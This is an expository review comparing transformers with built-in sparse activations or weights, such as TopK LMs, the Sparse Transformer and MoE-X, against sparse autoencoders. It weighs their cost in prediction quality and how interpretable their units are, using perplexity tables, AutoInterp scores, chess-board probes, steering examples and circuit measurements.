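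Gao and colleagues also had to choose a normalisation step that keeps zeros at zero. The original GPT-2 design uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the vector's average from every entry. The average of (0.9, 0, 1.4, 0, 0, 0) is about 0.38, so every zero would become −0.38 before rescaling. They used RMSNorm instead, which only rescales the vector.

The gates are mild because the sparse weights are meant to provide most of the interpretability. Some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between prediction and interpretability, but too much made it worse. Sparse weights also let the models have more active units before those units became polysemantic. Making the weights sparser concentrated the residual stream's activity in fewer entries, even without a gate on the stream.

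### How sparse are these models?

The fraction of units that remain active differs by a factor of about 250 between the designs:

| Model | What the gate acts on | Units kept | Active fraction | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Transformer | MLP neurons | 8 of 8,192 | 0.1% | Dense |
| TopK LM, 2,048 dimensions | Layer output | 64 of 2,048 | 3.1% | Probably sparse after each gated layer |
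| TopK LM, 1,024 dimensions | Layer output | 64 of 1,024 | 6.3% | Probably sparse after each gated layer |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Every read, write, neuron and attention channel | A quarter, such as 512 of 2,048 | 25% | Rarely exactly zero |

The active fraction is also the average unit's firing rate. If 64 of 1,024 units are active at every token, the average unit is active on one token in 16. The rate is one token in 1,024 for the ST and one in four for the weight-sparse transformers. Few concepts come up in ordinary text as often as once every 16 words. Some units can be active much less often than the average, but only if others are active more often. A low active fraction therefore allows more units to have narrow meanings.

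### Are the hidden states of a TopK LM the same as autoencoder latents?

Takahashi and colleagues are right that the TopK LM's hidden state and an autoencoder's latent vector have the same form. Both have at most k non-zero values and a learned direction for each unit. An autoencoder latent has one such direction, in the decoder, whereas a unit in the TopK LM has several, because the next layer multiplies the hidden state by several matrices and each has a column for that unit.

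Transformers with TopK built in typically have fewer units than sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder's dictionary is normally much larger than the vector it describes, which lets it separate features that share dimensions. Gao and colleagues say that typical autoencoders have millions of units while their own sparse models have thousands, and suggest that this difference may be why some of their models' units are still polysemantic. The TopK LM has the same limitation because its hidden state has one unit per dimension, so each layer has only 1,024 or 2,048 units for everything it needs to represent.

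The 22 gated layers of a 24-layer model have 22,528 units in total at the smaller width, but the same coordinate can keep its meaning from layer to layer, in which case its 22 units add only one concept. Takahashi and colleagues found one coordinate that responded to the word "work" in nearly all layers by the end of training.

Adding units to the TopK LM is also harder than adding them to the ST. Each unit is a dimension of the residual stream, so doubling the number of units doubles the size of every vector that passes between layers. The main attention matrices have a row and a column for each dimension, so they become four times as large. The MLP matrices only double, because Takahashi and colleagues kept the number of MLP neurons fixed. The widest model they tested had 8,192 units per layer, as many as the ST but far fewer than the number of latents in a large autoencoder.

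The ST has 32 units for each dimension of the stream, which makes it closer in width to an autoencoder than the TopK LM is. But the ST's sparse vector exists only inside the MLP layers, whereas each gated layer of the TopK LM passes only its sparse vector to the next. The TopK LM's sparse vector is therefore a more complete description of a token, though a coarser one.

### Turning the gate on gradually

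A unit outside the top k gets no gradient, so a gate that is fully on from the start could shut out units before they have learned anything useful. Takahashi and colleagues also reasoned that standard training methods suit dense models, and that a gradual change might therefore work better. They call this annealing, and compute the output of each gated layer as

y = a f(x) + (1 − a)(f(x) masked to the top k),

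where f is a function such as ReLU and a falls from 1 to 0. At a = 1 the layer is dense, and at a = 0 it is an ordinary TopK layer.

Take x = (0.9, −0.2, 1.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.7), with k = 2, a = 0.5 and ReLU for f. Then

f(x) = (0.9, 0, 1.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.7)

f(x) masked to the top 2 = (0.9, 0, 1.4, 0, 0, 0)

y = (0.9, 0, 1.4, 0.15, 0.05, 0.35).

The two largest entries keep their full values. The other positive entries and their gradients shrink by half, so these units can still learn. The vector y has five non-zero entries as long as a is above zero, even when three of them are tiny. The number of active units then drops from five to two all at once when a reaches zero.

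In the TopK LM, a falls linearly over the first 20% of training (4,000 of 20,000 steps), so the example corresponds to step 2,000. After that, only the top 64 units at each token receive gradients through the gate. Takahashi and colleagues report that annealing greatly improved training. But their published ablations, experiments that change one design choice at a time, vary k, the hidden size and the number of dense layers, but not annealing, so it is unclear how much it helps.

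Gao and colleagues anneal their weights instead, starting with all of them non-zero and steadily reducing the number of non-zero weights over the first half of training, or the first 80% for their largest and sparsest models. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. Annealing helped only when they also raised the learning rate (the size of each training step) in proportion to 1/√L0, where L0 is the number of non-zero weights. This factor grows tenfold when L0 falls a hundredfold. Korznikov and colleagues describe no annealing for the ST, and instead restart inactive neurons at regular intervals.

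### Leaving the last layers dense

Takahashi and colleagues left the last two layers dense to preserve what they call representational power. They tested this choice on an 8-layer model with 1,024 dimensions. The table gives the perplexity on held-out web text of the kind used in training, on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage from its wider context, and on Wikipedia articles:

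| Dense final layers | Web text | LAMBADA | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.40 | 133.90 | 44.93 |
| One | 17.06 | 108.80 | 52.88 |
| Two | 16.13 | 74.60 | 71.23 |

On web text, the first dense layer lowered the loss by about 0.13 nats and the second by another 0.06. A fully dense model still did better, with a perplexity of 14.67. Takahashi and colleagues did not report results for three or more dense layers.

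One likely reason for the improvement is that a dense last layer lets the model use all 1,024 dimensions of its final vector to score the 32,000 possible next tokens. Each dimension contributes a fixed pattern of scores, multiplied by the dimension's value. A gate on the last layer limits every prediction to a combination of at most 64 of these patterns.

On Wikipedia, perplexity instead rises by more than half, and the paper doesn't explain why. The benefit of dense final layers may therefore depend on the text. The paper's accuracy scores don't help settle this, because the scores for no dense layers and one dense layer are identical on all six tests, which is probably a copying error.

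Dense final layers also leave part of the model without sparse units. Two layers are a quarter of an 8-layer model but only a twelfth of a 24-layer one, and they turn the model's concepts into a prediction. Gao and colleagues included a dense part that is easier to interpret, a table with one entry for every pair of tokens. The model adds the current token's row directly to its scores for the next token. The table improves the loss and reduces the need for the sparse weights to store common pairs. Each entry shows how much the current token raises or lowers the score of another token coming next.

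## How much prediction quality does each approach cost?

Built-in sparsity can make predictions worse for everyone who uses a model, because the sparse model is the one that people deploy. A post-hoc autoencoder costs accuracy only when researchers splice it in, replacing the activation at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and letting the later layers continue from there. The resulting rise in prediction loss is the splicing loss:

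splicing loss = loss with the reconstruction − loss with the original activation

Both increases in loss are measured in nats, but they mean different things. A sparse model's extra loss affects its users on every token. Splicing loss, the increase when an autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the original activations, mostly measures how much of the information used by later layers the autoencoder has missed.

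### The TopK LM against dense models of the same width

Takahashi and colleagues trained TopK and dense models of the same width and depth on about 20 billion tokens of educational web text. The table gives their perplexities on held-out text from the same collection:

| Width | Layers | Dense | TopK | Extra loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 8 | 14.67 | 16.13 | 0.09 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 12.67 | 15.25 | 0.19 |
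| 1,024 | 24 | 11.76 | 14.96 | 0.24 |
| 2,048 | 8 | 11.22 | 12.32 | 0.09 |
| 2,048 | 16 | 9.89 | 11.77 | 0.17 |
| 2,048 | 24 | 9.33 | 11.63 | 0.22 |

With 24 layers, TopK raises perplexity by about a quarter. This increase hardly depends on width but grows steadily with depth. Going from 8 to 24 layers lowers the narrower dense model's loss by 0.22 nats, but the narrower TopK model's loss by only 0.08. At both widths, the 24-layer TopK model predicts slightly worse than the 8-layer dense one. One likely reason TopK hurts deeper models more is that each gated layer can lose information outside the 64 largest entries, and a 24-layer model has 22 gated layers, compared with six in an 8-layer model.

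Sparsity may not explain all of the drop in prediction quality, though. In the 8-layer model of width 1,024, perplexity falls from 18.75 at k = 8 to 16.13 at k = 64, but only to 15.81 at k = 512. At k = 512 the model keeps half of its entries, yet its loss is still 0.07 nats above the dense model's, compared with 0.09 nats at k = 64. The gate also applies a function such as ReLU, which removes negative values however large k is, and this could account for much of the remaining gap.

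The choice of k matters far more on Wikipedia articles, which differ more from the training text. The same 8-layer model has a perplexity of 71.23 at k = 64 and 24.19 at k = 512, compared with 20.96 for the dense model. These gaps correspond to 1.22 and 0.14 nats of extra loss, respectively.

### Does the TopK LM keep its abilities?

Takahashi and colleagues conclude that the TopK constraint "does not materially degrade language-model performance". They base this partly on six standard tests. The two ARC tests and OpenBookQA ask school science questions, HellaSwag asks for the right continuation of a passage, and WinoGrande asks which person or thing a word refers to. All five are multiple-choice tests, unlike LAMBADA. The scores below are for the 24-layer models of width 2,048:

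| Test | Guessing | Dense | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | About 25% | 64.06% | 32.62% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 37.49% | 27.90% |
| ARC-Challenge | About 25% | 29.52% | 21.42% |
| OpenBookQA | 25% | 25.40% | 27.80% |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 53.20% | 52.33% |
| LAMBADA | Near 0% | 38.81% | 35.11% |

The benchmark scores don't support that conclusion. The dense model is itself close to guessing on OpenBookQA and WinoGrande, so its scores have almost no room to fall when TopK is added. On ARC-Easy, where the dense model does best, the TopK model keeps only about a fifth of the dense model's lead over guessing. On HellaSwag it keeps less than a quarter. LAMBADA is the only test on which the dense model scores well above guessing and the TopK model scores close to the dense model.

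Much of this damage appears only on material unlike the TopK model's training text, so perplexity on web text doesn't predict it. The wider TopK model and the narrower dense model, both with 24 layers, have almost equal perplexity on web text, at 11.63 and 11.76 respectively. But the dense model scores 56.27% on ARC-Easy, nearly 24 points more than the TopK model. Its perplexity on Wikipedia is also lower, at 15.99 compared with 21.98. The TopK model scores 3.5 points higher on LAMBADA, however.

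The ablations can't show how these abilities depend on k, because some of their accuracy scores are unreliable. All six scores for k = 8 are identical to those for k = 64, and all six for k = 128 match the dense model's. The perplexities differ within each pair, so the repeated scores are almost certainly copying errors, like those in the test of dense final layers. The rows for k = 64 and the dense model agree with the main results, which suggests that the rows for k = 8 and k = 128 are wrong.

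### Wide sparse models against narrow dense ones

In the Japanese version of March 2026, Takahashi and colleagues now compare a TopK model of width 3,072 with a dense model of width 1,024, and the result looks much better for TopK. For 24 layers, they report perplexities of 2.246 for TopK and 2.465 for the dense model, which are far too low for web text. These numbers are actually losses in nats, because 2.465 is the natural logarithm of 11.76, the perplexity of the 2025 dense model of the same size, and the dense figures for 8 and 16 layers match in the same way. The real perplexities are about 9.45 for TopK and 11.76 for the dense model.

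The TopK model predicts better by 0.22 nats, but it is also three times as wide, which gives it between three and nine times as many parameters. Larger models usually predict better whether they are sparse or not, so this comparison mixes the benefit of size with the loss in prediction quality caused by the gate.

A comparison is more useful if it holds one quantity fixed. Comparing models with equal parameter counts shows how much sparsity worsens predictions for a given amount of memory, and comparing them at equal compute per token shows this for a given budget for running the model. Researchers can also fix the loss and work out how much larger the sparse model has to be.

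The results from 2025 allow a somewhat fairer test, against dense models of width 2,048:

| Layers | Dense, width 2,048 | TopK, width 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11.22 | 10.56 |
| 16 | 9.89 | 9.75 |
| 24 | 9.33 | 9.45 |

The TopK model is 1.5 times as wide as the dense one, which is enough for it to predict better at 8 layers but not at 24. Widening it further may soon stop helping. In the 2025 ablation with 8 layers, perplexity fell to 10.16 at width 4,096, then rose slightly to 10.28 at width 8,192.

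The larger TopK model also recovers some of the lost accuracy. At 24 layers, it averages 36.42% over the six tests, compared with 37.69% for the dense model of width 1,024. It scores below the dense model on ARC-Easy (47.05% against 57.37%) but averages slightly higher on the other five tests.

### How much extra width does sparsity need?

The Sparse Transformer provides a more systematic answer, because Korznikov and colleagues varied width and sparsity separately. They used the same data order and random seed for all 35 models and summarised the losses in one formula:

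loss = 1.696 · M^−0.038 · k^−0.015

Here M is the number of neurons in each MLP layer per dimension of the residual stream. For the main model, with M = 32 and k = 8, this gives

1.696 × 0.877 × 0.969 ≈ 1.44 nats.

The measured loss is 1.466.

The formula also shows how width can make up for sparsity. Going from k = 64 to k = 8 multiplies the loss by 8^0.015, or about 1.03. To cancel this, M^0.038 has to grow by the same factor, so M itself has to grow by

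8^(0.015/0.038) ≈ 2.3.

A layer with 2.3 times as many neurons can predict equally well while using an eighth as many at a time. Korznikov and colleagues consider this promising for larger models, because mixture-of-experts designs already widen MLP layers 8 to 64 times without a proportional rise in compute.

The figure of 2.3 could be anywhere from 1.9 to 3.0 if the two exponents are set at opposite ends of their 95% confidence intervals. The formula explains 94.4% of the variation in loss (R² = 0.944), but this is mostly the effect of width. Over the range of M and k in the experiment, changes in k produce only about 4% of the variation, less than the 5.6% the formula leaves unexplained. For the main model, the formula underestimates the loss by about 0.025 nats, which is more than half of the 0.044-nat increase in loss it predicts when k drops from 64 to 8 at that width. Very sparse models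 may therefore need more widening than the formula predicts.

Comparing the main model with a dense one doesn't require the formula. The dense model with the same loss has M = 4, or 1,024 neurons per layer, while the ST has 8,192. Excluding the vocabulary matrices, the dense model has about 4 million weights and the ST has about 22 million. The sparse model therefore needs eight times as many MLP neurons and nearly six times as many weights to predict simple stories equally well. It is unknown whether these ratios hold for a large model trained on ordinary text.

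### TopK inside the MLP layer on ordinary text

Asghari, Ram and Sinha (2026), in *On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations*, tested a milder version of the same design on Wikipedia articles. They compared small transformers that used ReLU in the MLP layers with otherwise identical ones that used TopK, and repeated every comparison with five random seeds.

Keeping 10% of the neurons made almost no difference, with average changes in perplexity between −0.6% and +0.7%. Keeping 3% usually cost something:

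| Width of the residual stream | 4 neurons per dimension | 8 per dimension | 16 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | +3.3% | +3.3% | +2.9% |
| 256 | +4.6% | +3.5% | +1.6% |
| 512 | +2.2% | +1.2% | −0.2% |

The drop in prediction quality shrinks as the MLP layer gets wider, as it does in the ST, and disappears in the widest layer of the largest model. This is partly because the models with ReLU were already sparse. In the smallest transformer, ReLU by itself left 13%, 9% and 6% of the neurons active at the three MLP widths. A gate that keeps 10% of them removes very little, so the comparison is weaker evidence about models whose activation function leaves nearly every neuron non-zero.

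The gate's position seems to matter more than the number of units it keeps. The wider TopK LM keeps 3.1% of its units, about the same share as the sparser models here, but its perplexity rises by a quarter at 24 layers while theirs rises by less than 5%. This may be because the TopK LM's gates probably also remove information that earlier layers wrote to the residual stream. The two sets of models also differ in size, depth and training text, so the comparison is rough.

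The method for selecting the largest values may also affect quality. *Spark Transformer* (2025) describes models that keep about 8% of their MLP neurons active. Adding a low-compute predictor to help select those neurons gave better results than plain TopK at the same sparsity, even though the predictor's main purpose was to save computation.

All of these models are small. The largest one from Asghari and colleagues has 101 million parameters and was trained on only 164 million tokens, so it may not have learned enough for sparsity to worsen its predictions.

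### Sparse experts

Mixture-of-experts models can have wide layers with less computation. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes MoE-X, a model in which every layer has eight blocks of neurons, called experts, and each token uses two. ReLU makes activations within each expert sparse, and a routing rule favours experts likely to have few active neurons. In a version trained on chess games, an average of about 166 of the 16,384 neurons per layer were active, or 1%.

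The table compares MoE-X with dense models of the GPT-2 design and with Switch, an ordinary mixture-of-experts model of the same size. One row shows a dense model with an autoencoder spliced in after layer 8. The last three columns give perplexities:

| Model | Active parameters | OpenWebText | LAMBADA | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 22.83 | 32.71 | 49.89 |
| GPT-2 small with autoencoder | 124 million, plus the autoencoder | 31.60 | 38.21 | 55.33 |
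| Switch, small | 180 million | 18.36 | 27.63 | 45.22 |
| MoE-X, small | 180 million | 19.42 | 28.11 | 43.80 |
| GPT-2 medium | 354 million | 17.19 | 24.31 | 37.87 |
| Switch, medium | 555 million | 15.43 | 20.82 | 35.41 |
| MoE-X, medium | 555 million | 14.78 | 21.34 | 35.01 |

MoE-X predicts better than the dense models, but it uses 45% to 57% more parameters for each token and stores many more. The comparison between TopK models of width 3,072 and dense models of width 1,024 has the same problem. Comparing MoE-X with Switch is fairer. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, the small MoE-X is worse than Switch by 0.06 nats and the medium one is better by 0.04. Results on the other texts are equally mixed, so making the experts sparse does not consistently worsen prediction here.

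The chess models had the same number of active parameters and nearly equal losses of 0.211 nats per character for MoE-X, 0.212 for Switch and 0.213 for the dense model. MoE-X had an advantage because Yang and colleagues started its training from the weights of a dense model instead of from scratch.

### What splicing costs

The spliced autoencoder in the table raises perplexity on OpenWebText from 22.83 to 31.60, a splicing loss of 0.33 nats. That is more than the TopK LM loses with 22 gated layers, even though the autoencoder replaces the activation at only one layer. The splicing loss depends heavily on the text. For the same autoencoder, it is 0.16 nats on LAMBADA and 0.10 on the Wikipedia articles of WikiText-103.

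More recent measurements are closer to the lower figure. Delisle and Tan spliced TopK autoencoders with k = 64 into the middle layer of several models and measured the loss on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Splicing loss (nats) | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.080 | 8% |
| GPT-2 | 0.081 | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.089 | 9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.115 | 12% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.238 | 27% |

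These autoencoders are small, with four latents per activation dimension, and were trained on only 5 million tokens. Larger and better-trained ones would probably reduce prediction quality less. The Qwen autoencoder raised perplexity by 12% despite explaining 99.96% of the variance. Handling the dominant direction of the activations separately cut its splicing loss from 0.115 to 0.065 nats, but cut the loss by only 3% to 11% for the other models in the table.

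Researchers often report splicing loss as a fraction of loss recovered, which can make a poor reconstruction look good. The fraction compares the autoencoder with an extreme alternative, setting the whole activation to zero:

fraction recovered = (L_zero − L_spliced) / (L_zero − L_original)

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.5 nats, which rises to 10.5 when the activation is set to zero. An autoencoder that recovers 98.2% of the difference leaves a splicing loss of 0.018 × 8 = 0.144 nats, enough to raise perplexity by 15%. Setting the residual stream to zero destroys nearly everything the model has computed, so almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison.

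The 98.2% score is the actual result for OpenAI's GPT-4 autoencoder. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* proposes a more demanding measure, which is how much training compute a model would need to match the spliced model's loss. For GPT-4, this was 10% of the original compute. By this measure, even a very large autoencoder loses the benefit of the last 90% of GPT-4's training compute. The increase in loss may still be modest in nats, because models improve slowly as training compute grows, but the lost improvements took most of the compute and may include the abilities that researchers most want to explain.

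Prediction quality also depends on the type of autoencoder. In the OpenAI team's experiments on GPT-2 small, replacing activations with a TopK autoencoder's reconstructions raised the loss less than using reconstructions from an autoencoder with another activation function, even when both had the same reconstruction error. Reconstructions with equal error can disturb the later layers by different amounts.

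These figures don't measure how much loss would rise if sparse units replaced the whole model. If splicing an autoencoder into one layer raises loss by 0.08 nats and the increases add up, doing so at 22 layers would raise it by about 1.8 nats, compared with 0.24 for the narrower TopK LM. The increases may not add up this way, and most uses of autoencoders don't require splicing at every layer. But a model trained with its gates has a clear advantage over one that receives reconstructions it wasn't trained on.

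Some of the splicing loss is easy to remove. The usual training objective penalises reconstruction errors by their size, whether or not they affect the model's predictions. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, added a second objective for the last 25 million tokens of training, a small part of the usual total. This objective penalises differences between the spliced model's predictions and the original model's, and it reduced the splicing loss by 20% to 50%. Several other fine-tuning methods gave similar gains, but combining them brought no further improvement, so they probably all correct the same simple error. The latents did not clearly improve, scoring better on some quality tests and worse on others.

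## Are built-in sparse neurons easier to interpret?

In small models, built-in sparse neurons are much easier to interpret than neurons in a comparable dense model. It is less clear whether they are easier to interpret than autoencoder latents, because few experiments compare the two directly. Recent work also suggests that neurons in ordinary dense models are more interpretable than many researchers had assumed.

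### How AutoInterp works

A person can judge how interpretable a neuron is by reading the texts that activate it, but this is slow, and models have thousands of neurons. AutoInterp uses a language model instead. Korznikov and colleagues applied it to 100 randomly chosen neurons of the ST. For each one, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read the contexts that activated the neuron most strongly and wrote a description. It then had to sort 20 new texts, ten that activated the neuron and ten that didn't, using only this description.

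The AutoInterp score is the share of texts sorted correctly, averaged over the neurons. If the description is "loud sounds" and the model correctly sorts nine of the ten texts that activate the neuron and eight of the ten that don't, the neuron scores 17/20, or 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5. A polysemantic neuron usually scores badly because a description of one of its meanings doesn't cover the texts that activate it for another reason.

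The test is easier to pass for neurons that are rarely active. Hardly any randomly chosen story mentions a loud noise, so the texts that don't activate the neuron are easy to recognise, and a vaguer description such as "sounds" might do nearly as well. A high score therefore shows that a description is useful, but not that it is exact.

### Sparse neurons against dense ones

Korznikov and colleagues compared the ST with three models that have no TopK gate:

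| Model | Neurons per layer | AutoInterp score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the ST | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the ST | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| ST | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The ST beats guessing by about 3.5 times as much as the dense model with the same loss does. Most of the improvement comes from sparsity. Widening the dense model from 1,024 to 8,192 neurons raises its score by only 0.06, with overlapping confidence intervals. Adding the gate at the same width raises the score by 0.20.

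Korznikov and colleagues also examined 20 random neurons by hand, four from each layer, and found a recognisable meaning for every one. One neuron responds to planning verbs such as "discuss" and "brainstorm", and another to the moral at the end of a story. A third responds to "from" in phrases like "tired from playing". Some are very specific, such as one that is most active on the colon or dash just before a story reveals something strange or beautiful.

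Weak activations are less consistent. At about a tenth of its maximum, the colon neuron is active on words such as "that" and "it" in sentences that reveal nothing surprising. The neuron for morals, however, still responds mostly to lessons at that level. TopK keeps the eight largest values even if some are small, so a neuron can be active because few others respond more strongly.

These neurons also have simpler things to represent than those of a large model, because children's stories contain a limited range of concepts. Most of the neurons represent surface patterns, characters' states and storytelling conventions. It is unknown whether neurons for abstract reasoning or factual knowledge would be as easy to describe.

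### Reading a mixture of experts as one wide layer

The ST experiment didn't score any autoencoder latents. MoE-X, the mixture-of-experts model of Yang and colleagues, provides the most direct comparison with autoencoders. Its neurons sit in separate experts, but they can be treated as one wide, sparse layer. If expert j has neuron activations z_j, output matrix W_j and routing weight ω_j, the layer computes

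Σ ω_j W_j z_j = W z,

where W places the experts' output matrices side by side and z joins all the vectors ω_j z_j into one. An expert that the router doesn't choose has ω_j = 0, so all its entries in z are zero. With two of the eight experts in use, at least three quarters of z is always zero.

The experts use ReLU in place of GELU, a smoother function that leaves nearly every neuron non-zero. To favour sparse experts, the router also needs to know how many neurons each one would activate. Counting them exactly would mean running every expert, so Yang and colleagues estimate the number. They assume that the inputs to an expert's D neurons follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which gives

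expected number of active neurons = D · Φ(μ/σ),

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. With D = 2,048, as in the chess models, an expert with μ/σ = −1 would have about 325 active neurons, and one with μ/σ = −2 only about 47, so the router would prefer the latter. With ReLU experts, this router cut the average number of active neurons from about 313 to 166.

### Finding the board in a chess model

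Chess lets researchers test units without relying on a language model's descriptions. Yang and colleagues trained models to predict the next character in records of chess games. The moves determine where the pieces are, so researchers can check whether each unit tracks a fact about the board, such as a white knight on f3. There are 768 such facts, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares.

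Their main measure, coverage, uses each unit as a detector that fires above some threshold, and scores it by F1. Suppose the knight is on f3 in 100 positions, and a neuron fires in 80 positions, 60 of them with the knight there. Its precision is 60/80 = 0.75, its recall is 60/100 = 0.6, and F1 is

2 × 0.75 × 0.6 / (0.75 + 0.6) ≈ 0.67.

Coverage is the highest F1 score that any unit and threshold achieve for each fact, averaged over all the facts. A coverage of 1 means every fact has a perfect detector.

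A model with 8,192 neurons per MLP layer reached a coverage of 0.53. A model with 2,048 neurons per layer and an autoencoder fitted to its residual stream reached 0.45 with a similar total number of parameters. This suggests that adding parameters to the model itself can improve interpretability more than putting them in a separate autoencoder.

The comparison is tilted towards the wide model, though, because the autoencoder had only 4,096 latents, half as many units as the wide layer had neurons, and a larger set of units is more likely to contain a good detector, which raises coverage. The result also mainly shows the effect of width. Yang and colleagues varied sparsity in a separate experiment, so the wide model was probably an ordinary one with GELU. When they added sparsity with ReLU or TopK, coverage usually rose, especially in larger models, but the sparsest setting was not always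 the best.

Their later experiments show how much the effect of sparsity depends on the rest of the model. The second measure in the table, reconstruction, is how well the whole board can be recovered using only units that detect a fact with at least 95% precision.

| Chess model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Dense, GELU, trained for longer | 0.377 | 0.674 |
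| Switch (ordinary mixture of experts) | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| Switch with ReLU experts | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |
| MoE-X, trained from scratch | 0.398 | 0.657 |

Replacing GELU with ReLU slightly worsened both coverage and reconstruction in the dense model. In the mixture of experts, the same change barely affected coverage but raised reconstruction from 0.734 to 0.829. Sparsity in the mixture of experts seems to produce more units that are reliable when they fire, but not better detectors overall.

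Much of MoE-X's lead also comes from starting with a dense model's weights. When trained from scratch, MoE-X has slightly higher coverage than a dense model with extra training, but a lower reconstruction score. Yang and colleagues note that each expert sees only a quarter of the tokens, so a model trained from scratch may need longer training. They also report that MoE-X beats the autoencoder at equal total size, but the version in the table has lower coverage (0.428 against 0.45), so that advantage must come from other sizes or from the reconstruction score.

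### MoE-X against an autoencoder on text

For ordinary text, Yang and colleagues used a stricter version of AutoInterp. They tested 1,000 random units per model, each on 100 texts that activated it and 100 that didn't. The activating texts came in equal numbers from ten bands of activation strength, so weak activations counted as much as strong ones. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote the descriptions and sorted the texts.

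The small MoE-X model scored about as well as autoencoder latents from GPT-2 small, and the medium one scored higher. This is the best direct evidence that built-in units can match autoencoder latents on text, but both MoE-X models are larger than GPT-2 small. The medium one uses more than four times as many parameters per token, so its higher score may be due as much to its size as to its sparsity.

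The autoencoder was also a weak baseline. It had 4,096 latents, only about five for each of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, and its splicing loss on web text was high. A larger dictionary could have separate latents for concepts that this one combined. The small model's result therefore shows that built-in neurons can match a modest autoencoder, but not that they can match the best one available.

### How selective are the units of the TopK LM?

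Takahashi and colleagues measured selectivity directly, without language-model descriptions. Their first measure, token entropy, shows how widely a unit's activity spreads over the vocabulary. They calculate the unit's average activation on each token and divide by the total, which gives each token d a share p_d. Then

token entropy = −Σ p_d ln p_d.

In the gated layers of the 24-layer TopK LMs, the average entropy of a unit is between 6 and 7, compared with about 8 to 9.5 in most layers of the dense models. If the logarithm is natural, as the notation suggests, a unit that responds equally to n tokens and to nothing else has an entropy of ln n. An entropy of 6 to 7 then corresponds to an equal response to about 400 to 1,100 tokens, and 8 to 9.5 to about 3,000 to 13,000, out of a vocabulary of 32,000. The average TopK unit is therefore much more selective than a dense one, but still far from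 responding to only one word.

The last two layers of the TopK LM have no gate, and entropy rises sharply there, so the gate probably causes the lower entropy in the other layers.

The dense baseline is weak, however. Takahashi and colleagues compare coordinates of the hidden state, and in a dense model nothing encourages these coordinates to correspond to concepts. The dense model's MLP neurons would have been a better comparison, and autoencoder latents better still. Dense hidden states also contain many negative values, which the formula can't turn into shares, so the dense model's scores depend on how the calculation handles them.

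The second measure, semantic entropy, tests whether the tokens that activate a unit are related. It takes the tokens with the highest average activations and measures the similarity of every pair, using the vectors that represent them in the model. It then sorts the similarities into 1,000 ranges, giving more weight to common tokens, and calculates the entropy of the result. The TopK LMs average 3.0 to 3.7 bits and the dense models 4.3 to 4.4.

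Low semantic entropy is a doubtful sign of shared meaning, because it means only that the similarities between tokens fall into a few ranges, which can all be low. If a unit responds strongly to just two unrelated tokens, each token is perfectly similar to itself, and the two have one similarity to each other. All the pairs therefore fall into two ranges, and the entropy is at most 1 bit. The unit would look highly coherent even though its two meanings were unrelated. Sparse units tend to respond to fewer tokens, so this effect may explain some of the difference between the models.

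### Steering with one unit

If a unit represents a concept, increasing its activation should bring that concept into the model's output. Takahashi and colleagues chose units with low semantic entropy and labelled them by hand based on the tokens that activated them most. They then added a constant, usually between 5 and 30, to one unit at every token while the model continued the phrase "Once upon a time".

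The output changed in the expected direction, but its quality varied. With the "science" unit, the model wrote a fairly coherent story about a young man visiting some scientists. The "history" unit produced sentences about Romans and Greeks calling people primitive. The "work" unit produced text about a power plant and an engine that "was being driven by a huge engine which was being driven by" something else. With the "number" unit, the model produced a string of number words, colons and the word "from" instead of sentences.

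These examples show that a single unit can strongly influence the text, but not how reliably it does so. Takahashi and colleagues picked the units by hand, printed one continuation for each, and didn't report how often steering works or how it compares with steering with an autoencoder latent. A useful steering method would change the topic without damaging the grammar, and only some of the examples do that.

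The ST allows a more precise test because researchers can measure the probability of a particular next word. In the sentence "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", one neuron responds to the character's hunger. When Korznikov and colleagues set it to minus five times its normal value, the probabilities of "eat", "eating" and "ate" fell sharply, and those of unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" rose.

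### How many neurons does one prediction need?

Interpretable neurons are more useful if only a few of them are responsible for each prediction. A circuit is a small set of units that together produce some behaviour. To find one for the hunger sentence, Korznikov and colleagues ranked the neurons by their effect on the probability of "eat" and searched for a small set that was enough by itself. They used two measures:

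faithfulness = P(eat) with only the circuit's neurons / P(eat) in the full model

completeness = P(eat) without the circuit's neurons / P(eat) in the full model

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. A circuit of 11 neurons had a faithfulness of 0.96 and a completeness of 0.20, so removing it cut the probability of "eat" from 98% to about 19%. Removing 11 random neurons made almost no difference. Some of the circuit's neurons respond to individual words in the prompt, and others respond to hunger or to a named character. Those in later layers raise the probability of verbs, especially "eat".

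Each of the 16 prompts tested had a next word to which the model assigned a probability of at least 80%. For 15 of them, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached a faithfulness of 0.95. The median circuit had 12 neurons, and sizes ranged from 3 neurons for "mirror" to 49 for "door".

A circuit can be enough to produce a prediction without being its only source. The three neurons for "mirror" reproduce the prediction almost perfectly, but without them the model still gives the word 90% of its original probability. Other neurons can evidently produce the same prediction, so the small circuit alone is an incomplete explanation. Larger circuits are better in this respect, with a median completeness of 0.12 at 20 neurons.

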